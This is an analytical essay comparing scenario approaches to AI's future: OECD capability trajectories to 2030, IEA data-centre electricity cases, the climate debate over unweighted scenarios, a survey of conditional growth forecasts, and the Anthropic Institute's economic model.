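Governments planning schools, power lines and labour policy for 2030 can't know which slowdown, if any, will come. Two international bodies have offered them sets of joint scenarios, without probabilities, instead of a forecast. They are the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly rich member countries on economic policy, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which does the same for energy.

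### Four paths to 2030

In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score the best systems of 2030 on nine scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. They also extend METR's time horizons to mid-2030, mostly by changing how long each doubling takes compared with the one before.

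| | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving; monitoring its own reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity; memory and learning; vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Handling objects; robotics | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Each doubling of the time horizon | stops after one more | takes 30% longer | takes the same time | takes 10% less time |
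| Software task done half the time | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | over a month |

The first column also gives the starting scores, which describe the systems of late 2024. The days in the last row are 24 hours long, so the 24-day task is 576 hours of work, or about three and a half months of a person's working time. Other forecasts of a "one-month" horizon usually count only working hours, so readers who compare them with this task will think the path is slower than it is.

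In the terms of the AI Futures Model, the last three paths set d, the factor by which each doubling gets harder, to 1.3, 1 and 0.9. The extrapolation is therefore a one-at-a-time analysis of d, with the first doubling fixed at seven months for software. Hobbs and colleagues call the accelerating path's 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary" and report that AI would reach that path's level in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, in 2034 if each took 3% less, and in 2037 if there were no speed-up.

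These dates all fit a threshold about 20 doublings above the software horizon of late 2025. That threshold is about 12 doublings past one month, where the OECD team ends its own curves because it thinks the measure breaks down. The dates also depend on the input that is held fixed. At the recent pace of 3.5 months per doubling, 20 doublings would take less than six years without any acceleration, which would move the 2037 date to 2031.

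### What moves together on each path

The four main paths assume that the relative rates of progress across capabilities stay as they are now. On the slowing path, for example, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last in all seven kinds of task that the team extrapolates, from mathematics to driving. This amounts to assuming a correlation of 1 between the changes in pace across tasks.

Eight variants relax the assumption. In "Digital-Only AI", a version of the continuing path, vision drops one point and physical skills stay at today's level. In "Forgetful AI", poor memory also lowers problem solving and social interaction by one point each, because both rely on remembering earlier events. This variant is more informative than changing the memory score alone, because it shows which other scores should fall too.

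The drivers come in bundles too:

- On the stalling path, larger models and more training in reasoning both stop paying off, and nobody finds an advance as important as the transformer. The historical comparison is the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960.
- On the slowing path, researchers have already found the easy improvements. Weaker gains then discourage investors, and the lack of money slows the growth of compute. The comparison is the discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s.
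- On the continuing path, compute and data grow at their current rates until 2030. Either scaling keeps working or new algorithms make up for it, as successive advances did for computer chips under Moore's law.
- On the accelerating path, scaling, new breakthroughs and AI coding tools all add to progress. The comparison is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020.

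However, the team offers other causes for every path. Progress might also stall because investment collapses, the public resists or governments intervene, and a technical limit might coincide with high investment. Several different histories could therefore produce each path. Comparing the slowing path with the continuing one can't isolate the effect of a chip shortage, because the slowing path might not include one.

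The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* separates capability from use more clearly. It groups five scenarios by three rates of technical progress, and scenarios within a group differ in other uncertainties, such as adoption and international cooperation. Two scenarios with the same rate of progress can therefore differ in how people use AI, although other factors may differ at the same time.

The OECD scenarios omit some combinations. Robots improve in both variants of the accelerating path, so no scenario combines human-level thinking with today's physical skills, even though physical skills have been improving more slowly. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then level off, but don't develop the idea. They also include no scenario in which compute growth slows while AI researchers speed up algorithms, which is the case that matters most for a compute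 cap. They cite conflicting research on whether algorithmic progress needs growing compute and leave the question open.

### How the OECD team defends all four

The team reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts and asked an OECD expert group to review the scenarios. It then listed arguments for and against each path. As evidence for a stall, it cited signs that scaling has brought smaller gains than developers expected, but it also noted that five years without a useful new algorithm would break with the past. Its case for the continuing path was based mainly on an estimate that power, chips and data would allow a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030. The trial evidence for the accelerating path is mixed. Coding assistants helped developers at three large companies finish 26% more tasks, but in another trial AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%.

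The team concludes that the evidence is "insufficient to discount" any of the paths. This standard is defensible for deciding what governments should think about, but it is low, because a path with a 2% chance would pass it as easily as one with a 50% chance.

The conclusion does not use all the information from the interviews. The experts expected levels in 2030 that matched the slowing and continuing paths. Some considered the accelerating path plausible, and others doubted that AI would match people even over decades. The experts' low confidence in their own predictions is a reason to give wide ranges, but perhaps not to omit numbers altogether.

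How plausible a scenario is also depends on when it is judged. The team used evidence up to October 2025, and its stalling path allowed time horizons on software tasks to double once more, to about 4 hours. A year later the best models were well past that. A stall could still happen, but it would now begin from a much higher level.

### The IEA's cases for electricity

The IEA projects something narrower, the electricity that the world's data centres use. Its 2025 report *Energy and AI* introduced four cases and set out their assumptions in the chapter *Energy demand from AI*. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) keeps the cases and updates the numbers. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity.

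| Case | AI adoption | Efficiency | Supply limits | 2030, TWh | 2035, TWh | 2035 in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | in line with industry projections of server sales | keeps improving substantially | shortages restrain growth, mainly before 2030 | 945 | 1,193 | about 1,200 |
| Lift-Off | stronger | about as in Base | industry and governments resolve shortages over time | 1,008 | 1,637 | over 1,700 |
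| High Efficiency | as in Base | faster gains in software, chips and buildings | as in Base | 868 | 1,013 | about 970 |
| Headwinds | slower, with weak revenue and less investment | slightly more overhead than in Base | local opposition and power shortages delay building | 833 | 942 | about 700 |

The new edition changes the highest and lowest cases more than the IEA implies. The IEA describes Headwinds as largely unchanged, but that scenario's figure for 2035 has risen by more than a third. In the 2025 edition, consumption in Lift-Off tripled between 2024 and 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. It now reaches only 1,008 TWh in 2030. The IEA considers very fast growth before 2030 less likely because memory chips, transformers and grid connections are all scarce, but it gives no probability. The gap between the highest and lowest cases for 2035 has shrunk from about 1,000 TWh to 700 TWh, although the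 IEA warns that demand after 2030 could turn out even higher.

### What the gap between two cases reveals

The IEA builds its figures up from shipments of servers. Leaving out storage and network equipment, the electricity use of a group of data centres is roughly

E = N · [(P_max − P_idle) · u + P_idle] · PUE

N is the number of servers, P_max and P_idle are the power each server draws at full load and when idle, and u is the share of capacity in use. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the building's total electricity use divided by the computing equipment's. A value of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20% to the equipment's use. AI adoption affects the result indirectly, through N and u.

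In the published tables, Lift-Off has the same average overhead as Base and almost the same ratio of electricity use to installed capacity, so the extra 444 TWh in 2035 comes from more installed equipment. But Lift-Off assumes both stronger demand and fewer shortages, and the tables don't show how much of the increase comes from each.

There may be no meaningful way to divide an increase between the inputs that produced it. Suppose customers want 100 units of computing and the industry can supply 100. If only demand or only supply rises to 140, use stays at 100. If both rise to 140, use reaches 140. An analysis that changes one input at a time would give each input an effect of zero and miss the increase of 40.

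The difference between Headwinds and Base also has several causes: slower adoption, construction delays and a change in where the work happens. In 2035, the large cloud companies and the operators of shared data centres use 288 TWh less in Headwinds than in Base, but companies' own, less efficient centres use 38 TWh more.

High Efficiency comes closest to changing a single assumption, because it keeps demand for digital services at the Base level. But it also changes where computing is done, which the totals don't show. In 2035, companies' own data centres consume 37 TWh, compared with 234 TWh in the Base case, while consumption everywhere else is slightly higher. The net saving of 180 TWh therefore depends on companies moving nearly all their computing into larger, more efficient centres, as well as on better technology.

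No case combines high efficiency with either strong or weak adoption. The cases also leave out strong demand with persistent shortages, and a glut in which companies build quickly but demand does not appear. If efficiency saved the same 15% in Lift-Off as it does in Base, consumption in 2035 would be about 1,390 TWh. That estimate makes the doubtful assumption that efficiency does not affect how much computing people want.

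### When cheaper computing raises use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power cheap enough for new purposes. Economists call the extra use a rebound, or the Jevons paradox when it is large enough to raise total consumption. The IEA expects this effect in AI, since efficiency makes the tools cheaper and more people then use them.

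The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. Suppose that the electricity needed for a given service falls to a fraction e of its old level, and the price falls in proportion. Use grows by a factor of e^(−ε), so total electricity changes by

e^(−ε) · e = e^(1 − ε)

After a tenfold gain in efficiency, e is 0.1. With an elasticity of 0.5, electricity use falls by about two-thirds. With an elasticity of 1, it stays the same, and with 1.5 it more than triples.

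However, the price does not always fall in proportion. According to the IEA, an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build and equip. Spread over five years, that is about $9,000 a year, compared with about $880 for the electricity to run one kilowatt all year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Better cooling saves only electricity, so it hardly changes the price of computing and should cause little rebound. An algorithm that halves the computation in a task also saves chips, so it can nearly halve the price.

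In the High Efficiency case, half of the saving in 2035, about 90 TWh, comes from lower overhead, where holding demand fixed is reasonable. The other 90 TWh comes from computing equipment that uses 9% less electricity for the same services. If the price of those services also fell by 9%, an elasticity of 1 would raise consumption from 1,013 TWh to about 1,115. An elasticity of 2 would raise it to about 1,230, slightly more than in the Base Case.

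Recent growth looks like a large rebound. The IEA reports that the energy needed for an AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If both figures describe the same mix of work, the centres did about 15 times as much work. Large AI providers reported three times as many active users, so the work done per user would have risen about fivefold.

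But these figures don't isolate the effect of price. AI companies also train models in these centres, and users moved to tasks such as video generation and long reasoning, which can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. Some users would have switched at the old price because the models had become more useful. The IEA adds that such trends multiply one another, for example when an agent calls an image model at many steps of a long task.

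Shortages also affect how much electricity efficiency saves. The IEA reports that memory production can support at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, roughly what the Base Case needs. As long as customers buy every server that factories can make, a more efficient model lets the same servers do more work but saves little electricity. Efficiency, adoption and supply therefore interact, and a forecaster who changes only efficiency has to say what happens to the other two. Holding demand fixed makes sense for a narrow question, such as what better cooling would save, but it is a poor guide to how much electricity the world would use if AI models became much more efficient.

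### The quarrel over probabilities

The argument about whether scenarios need probabilities comes from climate policy. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of future emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The following year it used them in climate models to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

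The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to scenarios without probabilities in *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (2001). He argued that governments deciding how much to spend on avoiding 5.8°C of warming need to know whether it is a serious possibility or a remote one. If the people who know the scenarios best refuse to estimate its likelihood, people who know less will. Schneider also warned against treating all temperatures in the range as equally likely. Even if all scenarios and climate models had equal weight, combining them would produce middling temperatures more often than extreme ones, just as two dice produce a seven more often than a twelve.

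Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC scenarios, answered in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001). They argued that scientists can estimate many physical probabilities from repeated measurements, but that the twenty-first century will happen only once. They added that population, income and technology depend on one another, so analysts can't assign each a separate probability and multiply them. In their view, probabilities supplied by experts would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

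The hardest problem for Schneider's position is that people choose their emissions, partly in response to the scenarios. If an official body gives a dangerous path a 30% chance, governments may act on the warning and make that path less likely. To set the probability, the body must therefore partly predict how its readers will respond. AI forecasters face the same problem, because a forecast of rapid progress may attract investment or provoke regulation.

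Granger Morgan and David Keith took the criticism of scenarios further in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008). A detailed story is easy to imagine, so it seems probable, even though each added detail makes it less probable. People who have studied a few detailed stories also find it harder to think of other futures, and the ranges they estimate become too narrow. Morgan and Keith preferred to assign probabilities to ranges of an outcome, or to start from an important outcome and work back to the different ways of reaching it. They did not want to assign a probability to each story, because one exact path has almost no chance of coming true.

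This largely answers the objections. The chance of a software horizon of exactly 24 days is practically zero, but experts could estimate the chance of one between a week and two months. They could allow for dependence by judging the outcome directly or by using a correlated distribution. A condition such as "if no government limits training compute" would separate the forecast from the choice it might influence. Some economists already attach probabilities to scenarios of AI progress. Grübler and Nakicenovic's remaining objection is that the estimates may be poor, and Morgan and Keith agreed that experts tend to be overconfident. But even a poor estimate is easier to criticise than each reader's private guess.

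### RCP8.5 as a test

The climate scenario RCP8.5 is a later example of how readers treat scenarios published without probabilities. It is the highest of four standard greenhouse gas pathways that climate researchers adopted around 2011, none of which had an official probability. Its name refers to the extra 8.5 watts of heating per square metre that it reaches in 2100. It was the only one of the four that assumed no climate policy, and its emissions were at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature.

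Many researchers and journalists nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were the expected result of continuing as before. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in *Emissions – the "Business as Usual" Story Is Misleading* (2020). The pathway required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, but coal use had been roughly flat for several years. It led to nearly 5°C of warming, and Hausfather and Peters thought existing policies pointed to about 3°C. They considered it useful for studying extreme risks, but wanted researchers to stop presenting it as the likely outcome and to be explicit about how probable different scenarios were.

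Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO2 Emissions*. They found that its total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of actual emissions, and argued that it remained useful for planning up to mid-century. This is a fair defence of the pathway for short-range studies, but it gives little support for using it to 2100, because pathways that start close together can separate widely later.

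The episode supports Schneider's main point. Researchers withheld a probability, and readers inferred one from the scenario's position as the only path without climate policy. But publishing a number might not have prevented this. The technical literature put the pathway at the 90th percentile of published scenarios, which is a rank rather than a probability, and few of those who used the pathway repeated it. Any figure from 2011 would also have needed revision, because solar power became much cheaper and governments adopted new policies. A useful probability would have had a date and a stated assumption about policy, and would have appeared wherever the scenario was named.

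The names of the AI scenarios could mislead readers in the same way. The IEA calls its Base Case the central projection, which many readers will take to mean the most likely one. The OECD's "Progress Continues" sounds like a continuation of the current trend, but it assumes that software horizons double every seven months, and recently they have doubled in half that time. Readers of RCP8.5 mistook an extreme path for the current trend. Readers of the OECD paper could err in the opposite direction, by planning for a path that is slower than the current trend.

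## Economic forecasts conditional on the pace of AI

A forecast of economic growth depends on how capable AI systems become and on what the economy does with them. A single number combines the two, so a reader who disagrees can't tell which part to dispute. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated them by describing three levels of AI progress and asking for a forecast under each. They also asked how likely each level was. The OECD and the IEA had declined to say how likely their own scenarios were.

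### The survey and its three scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Answering took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 2.5% of the nearly 4,900 experts the team contacted ended up in the sample, so the team reweighted the economists by experience and region to resemble the people it had invited.

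The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030:

- Under slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help.
- Under moderate progress, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. Robots do the dishes in any American home as fast as most people, and robotaxis can go wherever a human driver can.
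- Under rapid progress, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, which also compresses years of research into months or days. Robots can work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing while they do the dishes.

In the scenarios, an ability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as the people who do the work today. The scenarios don't specify how widely AI is adopted. Respondents read a reminder that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep capable systems out of use, so each growth forecast includes the respondent's own guess about how far firms would adopt the technology.

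Respondents first gave forecasts with no scenario attached, reflecting everything they believed about AI and the rest of the economy. They then gave a median forecast for each scenario. For some questions they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, but only for the forecast with no scenario and the one for the rapid-progress scenario.

### What the economists expected

On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Their other answers are medians.

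| Economists' median forecast | No scenario given | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, start of 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10% | 8% | 13% | 24% |

The economists expected labour-force participation to fall from about 62% today to 58.3% by 2050 overall, to 59.2% if AI progress is slow, and to 55.0% if it is rapid. The rapid-progress figure is sensitive to the reweighting and would have been 58% without it.

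The ranges under rapid progress are wide. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives 80% intervals of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 and 45.5% to 61% for participation. Even 7% growth is far below the rates that some AI company leaders predict. The surveyed AI experts' median growth forecast for the late 2040s after rapid progress was only 5.3%.

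The row on working hours helps explain the modest growth figures. Economists expected workers to use AI in less than a quarter of all hours even under rapid progress, though this was three times the share they expected under slow progress. In their written reasons, they most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

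Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would mean about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050. They subtract the labor force participation forecast under rapid progress from the one under slow progress. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which they round down. They warn that this doesn't isolate AI's effect, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways. A conditional forecast includes all those differences, as in the earlier example of compute growth and algorithmic progress.

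### Do the forecasts add up?

A respondent's overall forecast and scenario forecasts describe the same beliefs, so they have to fit together. For means the rule is exact. If scenario s has probability p_s and mean growth μ_s, the overall mean is

μ = Σ p_s · μ_s

The economists' medians happen to come close to this. Weighting 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% by their probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the overall forecast for 2025–2029. The same calculation for the late 2040s gives 2.6%, against an overall forecast of 2.5%.

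The rule need not hold for medians, however. Suppose someone accepts the economists' probabilities and is certain that growth would be 2% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 30% under rapid progress. Their mean forecast is 6.2%. Their median is 2.6%, and it would be the same if rapid progress brought growth of 3%. A forecaster whose median is close to the historical trend can therefore still believe there is a 14% chance of explosive growth. Most of the economists did not believe this, but that is clear from their scenario forecasts and could not have been inferred from the overall median alone.

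The overall median must still lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians. Every scenario has at least half of its probability at or below the highest scenario median, so the overall distribution does too. By the same reasoning, the overall distribution has at least half of its probability at or above the lowest scenario median.

The study applied both rules. Its weighted-average test was very loose. As printed, it flagged a respondent only if the average differed from the overall forecast by more than five times the overall forecast, so someone with an overall forecast of 2.5% could pass with scenarios that implied 15%. Under the range test, which was strict, the team wrote to respondents whose overall forecast lay outside their scenario forecasts, invited them to revise, and dropped the answers of those who did not. For growth to 2030, this removed 3 of the 69 economists and 106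 of the 401 members of the public. The revisions and exclusions lowered the economists' median forecast for rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%.

A respondent's percentiles can conflict even when the medians are consistent. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks growth would then be as likely as not to exceed 5%. That implies at least a 15% chance of growth above 5%, which contradicts an overall forecast with only a 10% chance of growth above 3.5%. When the team fitted a distribution to each respondent's percentiles, such conflicts appeared as a negative variance for the remaining scenarios. The share of economists with this problem was 11% to 21%, depending on the question, according to the main text, but 6% to 16% according to the appendix. Among the public it reached about 40%. Asking for both conditional and overall forecasts reveals errors that a single forecast would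 not, but it also shows how hard people find the task.

### Variance between and within scenarios

Karger and colleagues then asked how much of the uncertainty about growth comes from not knowing which scenario will occur. Take growth Y in scenario s, and write its distance from the overall mean in two steps:

Y − μ = (Y − μ_s) + (μ_s − μ)

Square both sides and average over the outcomes in that scenario. The product of the two steps averages to zero, because outcomes in a scenario lie above and below its own mean by equal amounts on average. What remains is the scenario's own variance, σ_s², plus the squared distance between its mean and the overall mean. Weighting by the probabilities gives

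Var(Y) = Σ p_s · σ_s² + Σ p_s · (μ_s − μ)²

The first sum is the variance within scenarios, and the second is the variance between them. The second sum divided by the total variance is the scenario's first-order index, as defined earlier for model inputs.

Respondents gave percentiles only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast, so the team merged slow and moderate progress into one scenario. With two scenarios, the second sum simplifies to p · (1 − p) · g², where p is the probability of rapid progress and g is the difference between the two scenarios' means.

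The published figures allow a rough check. If the medians are treated as means, growth averages 2.33% under slow or moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress, a gap of 0.97 points. The variance between scenarios is then 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.97² = 0.113. The standard deviation of growth in the pooled forecasts is 1.49 points, so the total variance is 2.23. The share between scenarios is therefore 5.1%, which matches the study's figure.

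### What the 5% refers to

The 5% is a share of the variance in growth itself, pooled over all the economists. It includes each economist's own uncertainty as well as their disagreements. The study separates these too:

| Share of variance in growth, 2025–2029 | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

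Most of the variance in the forecasts would remain even if all the economists agreed. Some of it has little to do with AI, since nobody knows whether there will be a recession or a trade war.

Karger and colleagues use the right-hand column to answer the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. In the survey, disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 0.3% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounts for 16.1%. The first figure is small because most economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7% and 20%, and forecast growth differs by only about one percentage point between the scenarios. Moving from 7% to 20% therefore changes expected growth by only 0.13 percentage points.

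Merging the slow and moderate scenarios makes the pace of AI look less important than it is. The economists disagreed most about slow progress. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 17% or less and another quarter gave it 60% or more, and merging the scenarios counts the effect of this disagreement as variance within a scenario. Keeping all three scenarios separate would raise the share of variance between scenarios from about 5% to 8.5%, again treating medians as means. Disagreement about the pace of AI would then account for roughly 2% of the variance, which is still much less than 16%, so the study's conclusion about these economists still holds.

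The rapid-progress scenario has no upper limit, so one respondent may imagine systems that barely qualify while another imagines far more capable ones. The study treats the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics, though part of it comes from their different assumptions about AI.

The dates further weaken the link between scenario and outcome. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth question covers the five years to the beginning of 2030. About a fifth of that period had passed by the time of the survey, and most of the rest would pass before AI reached the level described. The second question covers 2045 to 2049, when a world with slow progress until 2030 would have had 15 years to catch up. The share between scenarios is 5.3% for the second period, almost the same as for the first. The survey didn't ask about growth from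 2031 to 2035, which would have been a better test.

These features can explain some of the low share, but it is low mostly because the economists believe that even rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. If the uncertainty within scenarios stayed the same, the gap between scenarios would have to be about 4.2 percentage points for differences between them to account for half of the variance.

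The pace of AI can still matter even though it accounts for a small share of the variance. In the economists' forecasts, the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 after rapid AI progress than in the overall forecast, and a government may reasonably care about that difference.

### Software and household robots in one scenario

Each scenario covers research, problem solving, creativity, the ability to act independently, and robotics. Respondents had to choose the best match overall, even if they expected some abilities to advance much faster than others. Many probably expected this, since software has been improving faster than robots.

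Suppose a respondent gives AI a 50% chance of meeting the rapid scenario's standard in software and a 15% chance of meeting it in robotics. The chance of meeting both is 7.5% if the two are independent, and 15% if robotics meets the standard only when software does. Either way, the chance that software meets the standard and robotics doesn't is at least 35%, more than twice the chance of the full rapid scenario. The survey has no separate scenario for this outcome, so one respondent might call it rapid and another moderate while both follow the instructions.

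Karger and colleagues think this had little effect on the results. The written reasons show that respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. This makes the answers easier to compare but harder to use. If economists who forecast growth of 3.3% were picturing a world without good robots, their forecast is a poor guide to growth in a world with them.

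The problem is worse for forecasts about particular jobs. The economists expected manual and industrial workers to make up 8% of the labour force in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, compared with 11% in their overall forecast. That difference depends heavily on robots. A separate scenario like the OECD's "Digital-Only AI" would avoid this problem, and forecasters could give it a probability and a growth rate.

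### The Anthropic Institute's model

Karger and colleagues asked people what the economy would do under each scenario. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model to calculate what the economy would do under three scenarios, which it calls modest, substantial and extreme change. It assigns no probabilities to them. Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic.

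The model divides work into tasks. AI can affect only tasks in "cognitive" occupations such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62% of American workers. Robots play no part, which is one reason the scenarios stop in 2030. When AI takes over a task completely, the income from it goes to the owners of capital, and displaced workers look for jobs, mostly in other occupations. Eight inputs set the course of a scenario, and most of them change together:

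| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of finding work in another occupation (1 = as easy as in one's own) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
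| Share of missing staff that growing occupations advertise for each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Yearly persistence of the gap between cognitive wages and the level that would clear the market | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first three inputs multiply one another. To a first approximation, AI raises total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) by

0.6 · m · d · a

where 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of tasks AI can affect, d is the share of that work people do with AI, and a is the natural logarithm of the productivity gain factor. This gives 0.7% in the modest scenario. Changing only m to its extreme value raises the result to 1.8%, changing only d raises it to 2.2%, and changing only a raises it to 1.9%. Adding the three separate effects to the starting value suggests 4.4%, but changing all three inputs together gives 14.4%. (The full model gives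 13.4%.)

Reach, use and gains grow at the same time, so the product of the three accelerates. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios therefore appears after 2027.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
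| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Growth of 15.4% is nearly five times the 3.3% that Karger's economists expected from rapid progress, but the two figures cover different periods. The first is for a single year at the end of an accelerating path, and the second is an average over 2025 to 2029. Averaged over those five years, growth is about 2.3% in the modest scenario, 3.7% in the substantial one and 7.9% in the extreme one. Growth in the extreme scenario is still more than twice what the economists expected from rapid progress, even though the scenario includes no robots.

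The formula may explain the remaining gap. The economists expected that with rapid progress, AI would be used in 24% of working hours. If that means roughly 24% of tasks, and each gets 42% more productive, productivity rises by about 5% over five years, or one percentage point a year. This matches the economists' forecast that productivity growth would rise from 1% to 2%. In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 30% of tasks, which is not much more, but the gain on each is about three times as large. AI also replaces the worker in nine cases out of ten, and investors respond by building up a capital stock 56% larger than it would otherwise be.

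The share of the variance that lies between scenarios also depends on how far apart the scenarios are. Suppose someone gave the Anthropic Institute's scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, and was as uncertain within each scenario as Karger's economists were. About 60% of the variance in growth would then lie between the scenarios, instead of 5% to 8.5%. The share therefore depends on what a scenario includes. The calculation doesn't settle the argument with Cunningham, because Korinek and colleagues' scenarios fix adoption and productivity gains as well as capability.

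### Changing capital supply and wages within a scenario

Some inputs have no natural link to the pace of AI. One is the elasticity of capital supply, which measures how much more capital investors provide when the price for using it rises by 1%. Korinek and colleagues set it to 3 in every scenario, then reran the substantial and extreme scenarios with other values, changing only the elasticity.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Substantial: 1 | 3 | Unlimited | Extreme: 1 | 3 | Unlimited |
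|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +6.4% | +8.3% | +10.0% | +21.3% | +32.4% | +43.3% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | −1.6% | +2.1% | +5.6% | −9.2% | +9.7% | +30.1% |
| Labour's share of income | 55.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 45.2% | 49.1% |

If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more and keep most of the gains, but workers get a larger share if investors can add as much capital as they like at the old price. The assumed elasticity of capital supply changes the average wage by 7 points in the substantial scenario and 39 points in the extreme one, and in both it determines whether the average worker gains or loses. A sensitivity analysis around one central case would not have shown how strongly the elasticity's effect depends on the amount of AI.

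The researchers did the same for wage rigidity, the last input in the earlier list. It measures how slowly the wages of cognitive workers fall when demand for them drops. At 0, wages adjust at once. At 0.5, half of the gap is left after a year, and at 0.9, nine-tenths of it. In the extreme scenario, the results are:

| Wage rigidity | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
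| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +36.6% | +32.4% | +30.5% | +29.2% |

Cognitive workers face either lower pay or job losses, depending on how rigid wages are. Within this one scenario, unemployment ranges from 3.1% to 15.2% as wage rigidity varies, a wider range than the 3.9% to 11.9% across all three scenarios. GDP depends much more on the choice of scenario than on wage rigidity. Readers concerned mainly with unemployment therefore need the second table at least as much as the scenarios.

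This combination of formats works well because the scenario changes inputs that plausibly belong together, and the single changes then cover inputs that nobody can yet measure well. Korinek and colleagues published no table that changes capital supply and wage rigidity at the same time, but readers can set the inputs themselves in an online tool.

A footnote in the paper combines assumptions from two of the three scenarios. The reach, use and productivity gains of AI come from the substantial scenario. The 90% replacement of workers, the difficulty of changing occupation and the lack of new human tasks come from the extreme scenario, and the elasticity of capital supply is set to 1. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, only slightly less than in the substantial scenario, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its level without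 AI would take 84% of the economy's gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario, where the gain is much larger. By this measure, redistribution is hardest when moderately useful AI replaces people, a case that none of the named scenarios describes.

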